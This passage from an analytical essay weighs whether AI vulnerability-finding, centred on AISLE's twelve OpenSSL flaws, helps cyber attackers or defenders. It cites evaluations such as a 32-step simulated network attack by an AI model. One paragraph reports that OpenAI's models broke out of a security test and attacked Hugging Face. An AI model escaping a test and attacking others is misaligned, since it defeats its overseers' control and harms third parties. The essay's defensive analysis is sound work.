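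The better evidence is the six problems that AISLE found in unreleased code. AISLE describes its goal as "preventing vulnerabilities, not merely patching them after deployment", and its tool now reviews proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl. According to Fort, Stenberg routinely uses it to check his own changes. After the tool found a problem in the new OpenSSL cipher, one developer noted that it was worth checking all the library's ciphers of that type for the same problem. These examples show that developers find the tool useful, but measuring how much safer it makes each release would also require knowing how many flaws it misses.

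Another of Schneier's readers, Spellucci, argued that access to source code favors defenders, because a company that keeps its code private can analyze it directly while an attacker has to work from the finished product. This is a reasonable argument for commercial software, but it doesn't apply to OpenSSL, where both sides can read the code. Spellucci accepted that with open source, attackers and defenders race to find flaws. Schneier expects AI soon to find flaws in finished products without the source, which would weaken the defender's advantage for private code too.

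OpenSSL's developers discuss most proposed changes in public, so an attacker could run a similar tool on the same proposal on the same day. But the developers decide which code to release, and if they remove a flaw before anyone runs the code, an attacker who spotted it in the proposal can't exploit it.

Defenders may also be able to search more than attackers. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) discussed the September findings in *AISLE discovered three new OpenSSL vulnerabilities*. He called flaw-finding a "somewhat symmetric capability", meaning that AISLE's results also gave some idea of what attackers could do. He also saw evidence of a huge pool of flaws that existing AI could find and exploit. But he did not think this meant rogue AI systems could easily hack anything. Automated systems can fix flaws too, and he thought defenders would probably start with far more computing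 power.

Kulveit gave no figures for this. Some support came in April 2026, when, as Fort recounts, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies using Mythos to find and fix flaws in critical software. But the computing power helps only where someone uses it. OpenSSL attracts searchers because it is famous and widely used, while an obscure library in a hospital's equipment may not.

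### Taking flaws away from attackers

Some attackers, including intelligence agencies, keep zero-days for later use. Such a flaw loses value as soon as defenders fix it, even if they never learn that an attacker had it. For example, if an agency had found the High flaw in 2022, AISLE's report would have led to a patch that stopped the agency from using the flaw on updated systems, even if no one had detected its attacks.

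Spellucci argued that knowing about a flaw does an attacker little good once someone has fixed it. Another reader, lurker, replied that many attacks succeed before victims install the patch. Both can be right, because a patch eventually stops attackers from using the flaw but may first reveal it to others.

The January result does not show that any attacker lost anything, because there is no public evidence that anyone was holding one of the twelve flaws. The High and Moderate flaws would have been the most valuable to an attacker, since most of the others could do little more than crash a program, which is of limited use for stealing data quietly. The premise holds only if defenders find enough of the flaws attackers hold to make a difference. Hamza's independent report of the Moderate flaw shows that two parties can find the same flaw, but both were trying to get it fixed.

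If defenders remove the easy flaws, Schneier expects the remaining ones to become more valuable. Attackers might use them sparingly to avoid detection, or use them widely at once to make as much money as possible before a fix. Removing the easy flaws would raise what Slayton calls C<sub>a</sub>, the attacker's cost. This would probably deter ordinary criminals more than governments, which can afford to keep searching.

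### The long-run limit

On more theoretical grounds, Kulveit also thought it plausible that defense would dominate in the limit where "programs are proofs". Writing a program corresponds closely, in a mathematical sense, to proving a theorem, and developers can use this correspondence to write software together with a proof that it meets its specification. If a program comes with a proof that it never writes outside its reserved memory, attackers cannot find an overflow like January's High-severity flaw in it, however much computing power they have.

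He was less sure about actual programs, which are "leaky abstractions of the physical world". A proof that the signatures were correct, for example, would not have revealed the SM2 timing flaw.

AISLE found the OpenSSL flaws by looking for individual mistakes, without using such proofs. This can make a library safer, but it cannot show that no exploitable mistakes remain, so the January result offers little support for Kulveit's long-run argument.

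## The view that attackers gain, at least at first

If a small company could find the January flaws, so could someone who wanted to exploit them. That person would not have had to write a fix, wait for a release or persuade anyone to install it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to argue that the most advanced AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The paper, from the research group of the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, came out nine months before the January release.

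The argument has four premises. Both sides can run the same search, so an attacker could have found the flaws that AISLE found. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to remove all of them. Defenders are also slower, because they have to confirm a finding, fix it, ship the fix and get users to install it, while an attacker can act on it at once. Most software has no team like OpenSSL's, so the January result shows defenders at their best.

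### One search for both sides

OpenSSL's code is public, so an attacker with a system as good as AISLE's could have searched it in the same months. AISLE's count of twelve is only a rough estimate of how many flaws such an attacker could have found, and it may be low, since AISLE had found five more by April.

Guo and colleagues use the term "equivalence classes" for defensive capabilities that also help attackers. A tool that finds flaws for a developer will also find them for an attacker. One that traces the cause of a crash also shows where to aim an exploit, and one that writes patches can also write malicious code. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison.

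This premise is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the two sides share a capability. A company can likewise use a tool built for breaking in to test its own systems. If attackers gain more from this capability, the reason must be a difference in what each side has to do with it. The premise also assumes that attackers have a comparable system, which the January result cannot show.

### One flaw against all of them

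Two readers of Schneier's February post on the OpenSSL result stated the second premise directly. One of them, Celos, argued in a blog comment that AI of this kind mostly helps attackers, because "what matters is the vulnerabilities left behind, not the ones found". In Celos's account, a developer runs a model, varies the query a few times, fixes what turns up and releases the code. Attackers can then try many more variations, and only one has to succeed.

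Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 100 flaws and the developer has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all of them is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 percent, and on average five remain. Celos is right that defenders will almost never find everything, but they can still make the attacker's search much harder, because the attacker now has to find one of about five flaws instead of one of 100.

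Clive Robinson, another commenter, argued that attackers can search one narrow part of the code deeply, while defenders have to search all of it, often with fewer resources because their main job is to develop the software. This argument is strongest when searching takes a lot of work. If AI makes it easy to search a whole library, attackers gain less by focusing on one part. The twelve flaws AISLE found came from many parts of OpenSSL, which suggests that even a small company can now search broadly.

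Guo and colleagues add that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can easily adjust a failed attack and run it again, while a single missed threat may compromise the whole defense.

The flaw must still be useful to the attacker. Most of the January flaws could do little more than crash a program, so an attacker who wanted to steal data could have found several of them without getting any closer to doing so.

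### When one flaw is not enough

A single flaw is sometimes enough for an attacker to reach the data they want, as Heartbleed was. But attackers would probably have needed a second flaw to run their own code using January's most serious one. Even then they would have controlled only one program, and might have needed further flaws or stolen passwords to reach the data. Security specialists call it defense in depth when a system has several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next.

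Layered defenses reverse the asymmetry, because the attacker has to get past every layer and the defender needs only one to hold. If a system has three independent layers and an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose better tools raise the chance of getting past each layer to 50 percent. The chance of getting past all three rises to 12.5 percent. The attacker is two and a half times as likely to get past each layer, but almost sixteen times as likely to get past all three. So layers protect very well against weak attackers, but this protection falls quickly as attackers improve.

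The layers also have to be independent. If all three rely on the same faulty library, one flaw may let an attacker through all of them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman says the company designs systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe.

Specialists disagree about how well layered defenses will hold against AI, and one of them seems to have become more worried. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called such defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. For example, defenders can slow down suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. According to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation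 of Cybersecurity* (2025), an op-ed Lohn wrote seven months later described an AI-assisted attack as a breakdown of defense in depth against adaptive attackers working at large scale.

Adaptation would change how mass attacks work. Researchers at CSET note that when a worm or a network of hijacked computers attacks a given target, its many attempts typically all fail or all succeed. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog similarly argued that a defense that stops one of the growing number of unskilled attackers will stop them all. That holds only if they all try the same thing. A thousand AI agents that each adapt to the target would test its defenses in different ways, so a defense that stopped one might not stop the others.

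There is some evidence that AI can work through a long chain of steps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. However, the network had no active defenders to notice any mistakes the models made.

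The second premise therefore holds best for an exposed program with no other defenses behind it, and worst for a network with several independent layers of defense and people monitoring them.

### Acting on a finding

If an attacker had found the flaw rated High on the day Fort reported it, they could have started working on an exploit immediately, 44 days before any user could install a fix.

"At once" is an exaggeration, since attackers also need time to build an exploit that works. But a failed exploit usually does them little harm, whereas a bad fix can seriously harm a defender. Lohn points out that an unreliable patch could do the damage it was meant to prevent. Organizations therefore test fixes, resolve conflicts with other software and check the result after installation. Because attackers prioritize scale and defenders prioritize reliability, as Guo and colleagues put it, AI that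 is fast but often wrong suits attackers better.

Finding flaws faster does not shorten this process, and it may lengthen the queue. According to Anthropic figures cited in Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and developers had so far patched only 75 of 530 reported issues. The figures show that a large stock of known but unpatched flaws can build up, though they don't prove that developers were falling behind, since some of the other 455 may have been reported recently.

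Lohn recommends more funding for live patching, which updates a system without restarting it. Live patching would remove one reason administrators put off updates, though they would still have to test them.

### Software with no team behind it

OpenSSL had paid developers, a security policy and a release process when it received AISLE's reports. Much other software has none of these. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay from April 2026, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan sort systems by how easily people can confirm flaws in them and fix them. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to update, but household appliances and industrial equipment often are not, even when their flaws are easy to find. For these harder cases, they recommend a protective layer such as a restrictive firewall, which is a form of defense in depth.

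Cheap attacks may also change who gets attacked. Guo and colleagues assume that attackers strike only when they expect to gain more than they spend (in Slayton's terms, when V<sub>a</sub> − C<sub>a</sub> is positive). A criminal might be able to extort $2,000 from a small clinic. If the attack takes $10,000 of skilled labor, the clinic is safe however bad its security is. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a target even though its software hasn't changed. The forum post *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* calls such targets "secure-by-apathy" and predicts automated attacks on them at scale in the short term, even if AI favors defense overall.

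This is the strongest of the four premises, and the January result does not weaken it. OpenSSL still contained a flaw rated High despite close examination, so less examined software probably contains more flaws, including some that are easier to find. The first AI search of such software would also do the most good, but someone has to run it and then fix what it finds. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy fixes.

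### A lasting advantage or a difficult transition

Some of those who think attackers gain also think defenders will never catch up, because some flaws always remain and attackers need only one. Celos seems to hold this view, saying that getting better at finding flaws will never be enough and that only careful engineering will help. Robinson likewise thinks the odds almost always favor the attacker.

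In the transitional version of this view, attackers gain until defenders have fixed the flaws in old code. Chauvin explains in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that the past may be a poor guide because finding flaws has always taken so much skilled labor that attackers and defenders have each examined only a small part of the world's software. As AI lets them examine much more of it, Chauvin expects defense to win eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users too slowly.

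Guo and colleagues also expect the attackers' advantage to be temporary. In the longer run, they think defenders will benefit from early access to new models, AI that writes and checks patches, and software with mathematical proofs of security. Each round of repairs should make the next flaw harder to find. They base this forecast on a survey of how people had used AI at each stage of attack and defense, and on arguments about incentives. The survey is now badly out of date. In early 2025 the best models scored only about 30 percent on a test of recognizing vulnerable code, and AISLE began finding flaws in OpenSSL a few months later. The arguments hold up better. More reliable models do reduce the defenders' disadvantage, since defenders are the ones who can't tolerate errors. Such models do less to speed up the installation of patches, because much of the delay comes from how organizations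 work.

Other policy work from 2025 is more cautious. Lohn writes that there is "no single answer" to which side AI will favor. He collected arguments from the literature, without judging whether they were valid, and considered how more advanced AI would strengthen or weaken each one. He expects AI to make systems harder to attack as long as defenders keep pace with the discovery of new flaws. In his analysis, the balance shifts most toward offense if AI becomes adept at finding new vulnerabilities or new methods of attack. AISLE's result suggests that AI is now adept at finding new vulnerabilities, though whether defenders are keeping pace is a separate question.

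In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers finds that AI has so far helped defenders, but warns that more autonomous systems could tip the balance toward attackers. He reasons that complex operations take skilled people a long time to plan and carry out, which limits what attackers can do, and that AI able to run a whole operation would remove this limit. His concern is with what happens after a flaw is discovered, so the OpenSSL result bears on it only indirectly.

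### Schneier's position

Schneier can be quoted on either side, so the order of his statements matters. In October 2025 he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI threatened "to tip the scales completely". They also sketched ways defenders might benefit, and called all of it speculation.

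His February 18, 2026 remark on the OpenSSL result was much more restrained. He wrote that AI was changing cybersecurity faster than expected and added, "This capability will be used by both offense and defense." He did not say which side would benefit more, and the warnings about attackers beneath the post came from his readers.

By spring he had separated the short term from the long term. In the April essay, he and Raghavan wrote that AI would favor the "defense eventually, probably", but expected perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" first. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, published in May, he argued that the short term would be more dangerous because many systems will never get a fix and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it. In the long term, he expected AI to write more secure software, which would give defenders the advantage.

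He has not held that long-run view with much confidence. In June, Schneier (2026) said in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that it was unclear who would win, and that the balance in computer security can tip overnight and tip back the next night. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, raised a problem for any account in which the transition ends. If models keep improving, newer models will attack software that older ones wrote. Next year's tools may find flaws that this year's miss, so defenders would have to recheck and fix their code with each generation of models, and attackers could gain again whenever defenders were slow to do it.

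He concluded from this that defenders need the best models available, and he opposes restrictions on what those models will do. His example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026 after breaking out of a security test. Because OpenAI and Anthropic limit the use of their models for security work, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to analyze the attack and used a Chinese model instead.

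### When defenders get the tool first

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, is a partial test of the view that attackers gain at first. Mosk compared large American firms that had the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch.

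Much of that fall in the share exploited probably reflects a rise in disclosures, since the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change in Mosk's comparison with large firms outside China. The finding is still evidence against an early surge in attacks, because attackers also learned of a flaw from each disclosure but did not exploit more of them.

But the conditions were unusually good for defenders. They had access to the model while the public did not, and they were among the largest software makers in the world, so the study provides little evidence about the first and fourth premises. Mosk also observed when firms released fixes but not when users installed them. Some of the benefit reached other software. After the launch, outside researchers who had searched only these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies'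 products. That helps products whose makers can respond to a report, but not equipment that nobody maintains.

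## The view that the result says little about the balance

A third view is that AISLE did find the twelve flaws, but that almost nothing can be concluded from them about the balance between attack and defense. It has no single advocate. Skeptics have separately objected, mostly in online comments, that the account comes from the company selling the tool, that "twelve of twelve" is not a detection rate, that most of the flaws are minor, and that OpenSSL may be an unusually easy place to find flaws. Some of these objections concern only how impressive the work was, not what it means for the balance.

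### A company's account of its own product

Celos, the commenter under Schneier's post who thought attackers would gain, also said counts like AISLE's were a bogus measure of success that sellers of AI promote to keep the hype going. AISLE does sell a product, and it wrote the account most people have read. There it describes finding a real security flaw in OpenSSL as "extraordinarily difficult", which makes its product look better.

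The reply is that OpenSSL's developers checked and accepted all twelve reports. This is stronger evidence than a company's results on its own benchmark, because a company can't make another project publish a security advisory.

OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* lists AISLE as an in-kind supporter because AISLE gives the project access to its code analyzer. Black Duck is also listed, for a similar service. AISLE's support is a reason to give slightly less weight to praise from OpenSSL's officials, but it is no real reason to doubt that the flaws were real, because anyone can read the faulty code and the repair.

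OpenSSL's acceptance doesn't settle what the search cost, which matters at least as much for the balance between attack and defense.

### What "twelve of twelve" measures

"Twelve of twelve" means that OpenSSL fixed twelve reported flaws in one release and AISLE had reported all of them. A detection rate would be the share of all the flaws in the code that AISLE found, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were.

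If OpenSSL contained 15 flaws when AISLE started searching, finding 12 of them would be a detection rate of 80 percent. If it contained 500, the rate would be 2.4 percent. The headline would be "twelve of twelve" in both cases, as long as nobody else reported a flaw in time for the release.

The difference matters a great deal to attackers. If one already knew of a single flaw from the original stock, and it was equally likely to be any of them, the chance that AISLE's work eliminated it would be 80 percent in the first case and 2.4 percent in the second. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, and researchers have ways of estimating how many remain, but the January count alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

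The total was probably well above twelve. By November, the tracking site stack.watch's page *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* listed 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with 18 for all of 2025. Some of the 68, however, may be in code written since January.

Fort has made the same argument about a competitor. In May 2026, the curl project had Anthropic's Mythos examine its code, and Mythos found one flaw that received a CVE. When a commenter suggested that the count was low because curl was secure, Fort replied that AISLE had then searched the corrected code and found six more flaws that received CVEs, all of which Mythos had missed. The reasoning is sound, and it also applies to AISLE, whose twelve finds in OpenSSL don't show how many flaws it missed there.

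AISLE's share also depends on who else is searching. If a competitor had reported twelve other flaws in the same months, AISLE's share would have been half as large, with no change in the quality of its system. Something like this happened in April, when several other teams were searching OpenSSL. By Fort's count, AISLE found five of the seven flaws in that release. A tally can also depend on who reports first. In a June advisory, OpenSSL (2026) credited one flaw to a University of Illinois researcher who had reported it nine days before AISLE did.

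Even without a detection rate, the twelve confirmed flaws set a minimum for what AI can find. In a November 2025 comment, Fort counted 15 OpenSSL CVEs for 2022, 18 for 2023 and 9 for 2024, so one company supplied roughly a normal year's worth in a single release. This is good evidence that finding flaws has become faster, but it doesn't show what fraction of them defenders can remove.

### How reports become a release

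The number twelve also depends on when OpenSSL publishes. AISLE's reports arrived over four months, and OpenSSL published them on one day.

The total could easily have been different. According to Mraz, Fort first reported the flaw rated Moderate on September 11, 2025, before the September 30 release, and followed up in November with a colleague. If OpenSSL had been able to fix it in September, AISLE would have had four flaws in that release and eleven in January. Mraz's email was a corrected version of the January advisory, sent the same day, that added two flaws AISLE had reported on January 8. Without those two, the headline would have been "ten of ten".

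OpenSSL's rules also affect the count, especially for Low-severity flaws. In March 2026, Mraz announced a single Low-severity flaw on its own and said the fix would wait for the next release. Under its current policy, OpenSSL publishes a weekly summary announcing the Low-severity flaws it has fixed.

If that policy had applied the previous winter, the ten Low flaws would probably have been disclosed a few at a time over several weeks. Only the High and Moderate flaws would have had to wait for the January release. AISLE's work and the danger to users would have been the same, but there would have been no "twelve of twelve" result.

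### Ten Low ratings

Ten of the twelve flaws are rated Low, so the count may be a poor guide to how many usable attacks AISLE prevented. Mraz explained that the flaw in timestamp responses is rated Low because few people use the protocol and the worst outcome is a crash. Another Low-rated flaw made the command-line signing tool ignore everything after the first 16 MB of a file. It mainly puts at risk people who both sign and verify with the faulty command, because a recipient who checks the whole file through the library will reject the signature.

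Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, includes its own copy of OpenSSL. Node.js' *OpenSSL Security Advisory Assessment, January 2026* (2026) reports that three of the twelve flaws affected Node.js. An attacker could trigger those three only by supplying a malicious PKCS#12 file, and such files usually come from a trusted local source. The flaw rated High did not affect Node.js, because it doesn't use OpenSSL's CMS functions. The developers therefore included the fixes in regular releases rather than a special security release.

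A count of flaws for the whole library doesn't show how many are useful against a particular product. An attacker who knew about all twelve in advance would have gained very little against Node.js servers, but might have gained a lot from just one of them against a mail gateway that decrypts CMS messages.

AISLE's defenders reply that OpenSSL turns down most reports. According to Fort, most reported problems are not security flaws, and developers fix most of the rest as ordinary bugs, without a CVE. This is a good answer to the suspicion that AISLE padded its count with trivial bugs, but a weaker answer to doubts about whether attackers could use the flaws, because OpenSSL can accept a bug as a security flaw without anyone showing that it can be exploited.

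### Skeptics of the first findings

People had already argued about this in October 2025, when only the first three OpenSSL flaws AISLE found were public. Kulveit posted about them on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and asked how impressive the findings were.

The most informed skeptic was a commenter called lc, who worked for a company with a competing scanner. That company had reported several similar memory errors to OpenSSL in the previous month, and lc wasn't sure that any had received a CVE. If OpenSSL often fixed such problems without assigning a CVE, finding three of the year's four CVEs was less remarkable than it sounded. lc also warned that AI security startups tend to credit an AI with findings that took a lot of human work.

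Fort replied that OpenSSL, not AISLE, had assigned the CVEs, and that some of AISLE's reports had also led to fixes without CVEs. He added that the system had found the flaws by itself and that people had only verified them and dealt with the maintainers. His point about CVEs partly supports lc, since it confirms that the CVE count understates how many problems people were finding. The only evidence for his claim about the amount of human work is still AISLE's own account.

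lc was fairly generous about the flaws themselves. The two memory errors could crash a program but could not on their own let an attacker read data or run code, because modern compilers add protections. Attackers can sometimes combine such errors into something more dangerous, however, and lc thought any security flaw in OpenSSL was "pretty impressive".

Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, who is not a security professional, thought that all three flaws had low real-world severity and that two were in places where people probably weren't looking much. Samin was more impressed by the timing flaw, since finding it means noticing that an operation's duration varies and working out why that is dangerous. Fort agreed that the flaws were not in the same class as Heartbleed but said they were well worth fixing, and pointed out that OpenSSL had also fixed them in its older supported versions.

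One of the new flaws in the January release was rated High, so some of this criticism no longer applies. But Samin's point about neglected places still partly holds, because most of the January flaws were also in less used parts of the library. A flaw that survives for years in rarely examined code is weaker evidence of the limits of human review than one that survives in the TLS code.

### BoringSSL and the twelve flaws

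Google split BoringSSL off from OpenSSL in 2014 and has developed it separately since. After the January release, Google published a table showing that none of the twelve flaws affected it. BoringSSL gives two main reasons, which overlap for three of the flaws:

| Google's reason | Flaws | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Google removed the affected code at the fork | 4 | CVE-2025-68160, CVE-2025-69418, CVE-2025-69421, CVE-2026-22795 |
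| The flaw entered OpenSSL after the fork, in a module Google had removed | 3 | CVE-2025-15467 (High), CVE-2025-69420, CVE-2026-22796 |
| The flaw entered OpenSSL after the fork | 5 | CVE-2025-11187 (Moderate), CVE-2025-15468, CVE-2025-15469, CVE-2025-66199, CVE-2025-69419 |

One row conflicts with AISLE's account. Google says CVE-2026-22796 entered OpenSSL after the fork, while Fort traces it to the 1990s. OpenSSL's records don't show who is right, because the oldest version OpenSSL checked, 1.0.2, came out after the fork. The flaw doesn't affect BoringSSL in either case, because BoringSSL no longer has the module.

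The comparison strongly supports the conclusion that removing code protects users without anyone having to search for flaws. Google didn't need to know about the seven flaws in the first two rows, including the one rated High. It had dropped support for CMS messages, timestamps and the VMS operating system years earlier, so its code didn't contain those mistakes. This protection works equally well when attackers have better tools than defenders. It also takes little work, at least for a project that can do without the features.

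The comparison is much weaker evidence that BoringSSL's remaining code is better. Five of the flaws arose in OpenSSL after the projects separated in 2014, so BoringSSL didn't inherit them. BoringSSL's developers may have made different mistakes since then, but a table of OpenSSL's flaws wouldn't include those. A fair test would run AISLE's system on both libraries with the same effort and compare the number of flaws found per line of code.

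Some direct evidence favors BoringSSL. Its developers wrote their own code for compressed certificates, and it correctly checks the length that OpenSSL failed to check. At least three of the January flaws came from a mistake in reading `ASN1_TYPE`, a structure that can hold different kinds of value, along with a label identifying the kind. A program that doesn't check the label can treat a number as a memory address and crash. BoringSSL still uses this structure, so Google's developers checked every place in the library that reads it and found no such mistakes.

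Google can also remove features from BoringSSL more easily, because it builds the library mainly for its own products and doesn't promise outsiders a stable interface. OpenSSL serves thousands of unrelated programs, some of them very old, and many of their users need the features that Google removed. If OpenSSL dropped CMS, people who rely on encrypted mail would have to use another library, which would have its own flaws.

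### Criticism of OpenSSL's engineering

Other people who know the code well also think OpenSSL is a special case. Two weeks before the January release, Kehrer and Gaynor (2026) criticized the project at length in *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography*. They maintain the main cryptography library for Python and had relied on OpenSSL for twelve years. They think the project improved a great deal after Heartbleed and then went wrong with version 3.0 in 2021.

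Their first complaint is that OpenSSL is too complex. To perform one step of a new key exchange method called ML-KEM, a programmer needs 37 lines of code with OpenSSL and 19 with BoringSSL. They also find OpenSSL's source code miserable to read because it is hard to trace which code runs. Code like this is hard for people to review, and AI may have an advantage partly because it doesn't get tired.

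Kehrer and Gaynor also say that OpenSSL tolerates unreliable tests. Version 3.0.4 contained a critical memory error in the code for RSA, a common encryption method. The automated tests caught it, but only when they happened to run on a machine with a certain type of processor. Developers apparently took the occasional failures for the usual unreliability and released the version anyway. Three years later, when Kehrer and Gaynor were preparing a talk about these problems, five of the ten most recent code changes had failing tests.

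They don't accept lack of money as an excuse, since OpenSSL's two organizations employ more software engineers than work full time on either of its forks, BoringSSL and LibreSSL. They plan to depend less on OpenSSL and may eventually drop it.

Only some of the January flaws fit this criticism. The two most serious are recent enough, but seven of the others are older than the version that Kehrer and Gaynor blame for the decline. In their article, they discuss how OpenSSL's developers work and don't estimate how many flaws the code contains.

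They recommend moving to a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most errors like the overflow rated High. On the social network Mastodon, a user called cpu linked their article to BoringSSL's table and guessed that the gains might be marginal if all of OpenSSL's C code became Rust overnight and nothing else changed, because the same developers would keep making the same kinds of decisions. That seems too pessimistic for the January flaws, because four of the twelve, including the two most serious, can make a program write outside its reserved memory, which Rust normally prevents. But Rust would not have stopped the signing tool from ignoring the end of a large file.

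If these critics are right, the January result is less impressive as a test of AI against excellent code. It may still be representative of how AI performs against the code people use, much of which has fewer developers and worse tests than OpenSSL. According to Fort, AISLE had received more than 100 CVEs by early 2026 in over 30 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium.

### What kind of evidence would bear on the balance

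Fort warns against relying on large counts of findings. He writes that what matters is how many made software more secure, and he suggests asking whether the targets were important, whether independent maintainers confirmed the flaws and whether the fixes reached official releases. The OpenSSL work does well on all three. But these questions are about what defenders did, and the answers could all be favorable even if attackers broke in through other flaws as often and as easily as before.

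In Slayton's terms, the balance depends on what attackers and defenders each gain and spend. A count of fixed flaws doesn't measure either directly. The count could rise because defenders are removing attackers' opportunities, or because there were far more flaws than anyone thought.

Measuring the time and money needed for an attack would be more informative. For example, every six months researchers could ask a skilled team to use the best available AI to break into a fully updated copy of a common mail server. If breaking in took more time and money even as the team's AI got better, defense would be improving faster than attack for that kind of system. The prices that brokers pay for working exploits would be a rougher measure because they also depend on the number of buyers.

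Researchers could also track measures of harm over time, such as how many organizations attackers break into through software flaws and how much those organizations lose, relative to what they spend on security. These figures are hard to interpret because many victims never report an attack, many attacks start with a stolen password, and losses can rise because there are more criminals. It would help to compare software that defenders have searched with AI against similar software that they haven't, before and after the search. Mosk's study of the firms that received Mythos has roughly this design, though it measures how often attackers exploited flaws, not how much damage they did.

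## Whether a code base runs out of flaws

The January fixes made OpenSSL much safer if the library had only a few flaws left, but barely safer if it had thousands. A code base's flaws are depleted when people find and fix them faster than programmers add new ones. If this can happen, AI that finds flaws should eventually help defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed. Otherwise, each improvement in the tools gives attackers new flaws to find.

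### Sparse or dense

In a 2014 conference talk, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security specialist Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question he credited to Schneier. Geer wanted the US government to buy every vulnerability on the market, at ten times any rival offer, and publish them all. This would eventually empty attackers' stockpiles if vulnerabilities are sparse, but if they are dense, it would cost taxpayers and software makers a great deal and change little.

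Eric Rescorla had already doubted that searching for flaws was worthwhile in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He argued that when a defender publishes a flaw, attackers learn of it too, and users who are slow to install the fix may suffer attacks that would otherwise never have happened. Publishing is worth it only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if the software ends up with noticeably fewer flaws. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems, using a government database of vulnerabilities, but could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in the same product at a constant rate for years.

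In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and traced each reported flaw to the version in which it first appeared. Of these flaws, 62 percent were already in the first version studied. People reported these old flaws less often over time, as they would if the flaws were running out. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

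Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. The rate of reports can fall because few flaws remain or because fewer people are looking, and it can stay steady as flaws run out if more people join the search. The same problem affects any interpretation of OpenSSL's record since AISLE began.

### More effort on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws, growing investment favors attack while both sides invest little, and defense once both invest a lot. In the software model, it eventually favors defense because defenders who search hard enough leave attackers almost no flaws to find.

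A small example shows how this works. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw they find. The attacker holds a particular unfixed flaw if the attacker finds it, with probability p, and the defender misses it, with probability 1 − p. The chance of both is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw is therefore

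1 − (1 − p(1 − p))<sup>20</sup>

| Chance p of finding each flaw | Attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw | Average number of unfixed flaws the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 62% | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 0.2 |

The attacker is equally unlikely to succeed whether both sides have a 0.01 or a 0.99 chance of finding each flaw. At 0.01 the attacker finds almost nothing, and at 0.99 the defender has fixed almost everything. The attacker's chance of success is at least 85 percent anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A defender who went from finding a tenth of the flaws to finding nine tenths would be no safer if the attacker improved just as much.

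The example assumes that:

- all 20 flaws are equally easy to find, and any one of them is enough for an attack;
- both sides search equally well, and what one side finds doesn't depend on what the other finds;
- every user has the fix as soon as the defender finds the flaw;
- programmers add no new flaws.

The attacker's chance of holding an unfixed flaw depends heavily on how many flaws there are. With 2,000 flaws instead of 20, an attacker at p = 0.99 would hold about 20 unfixed flaws on average and would almost certainly hold at least one. To bring that chance back down to 18 percent, p would have to reach 0.9999. Defense can therefore still win in a code base with many flaws, but that stage is much further away.

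New flaws weaken the defender's position even when p is high. If p were 0.99 and programmers added 20 new flaws every year, an attacker would have an 18 percent chance of holding at least one unfixed flaw from any given year's batch, and about a 63 percent chance of holding at least one over five years.

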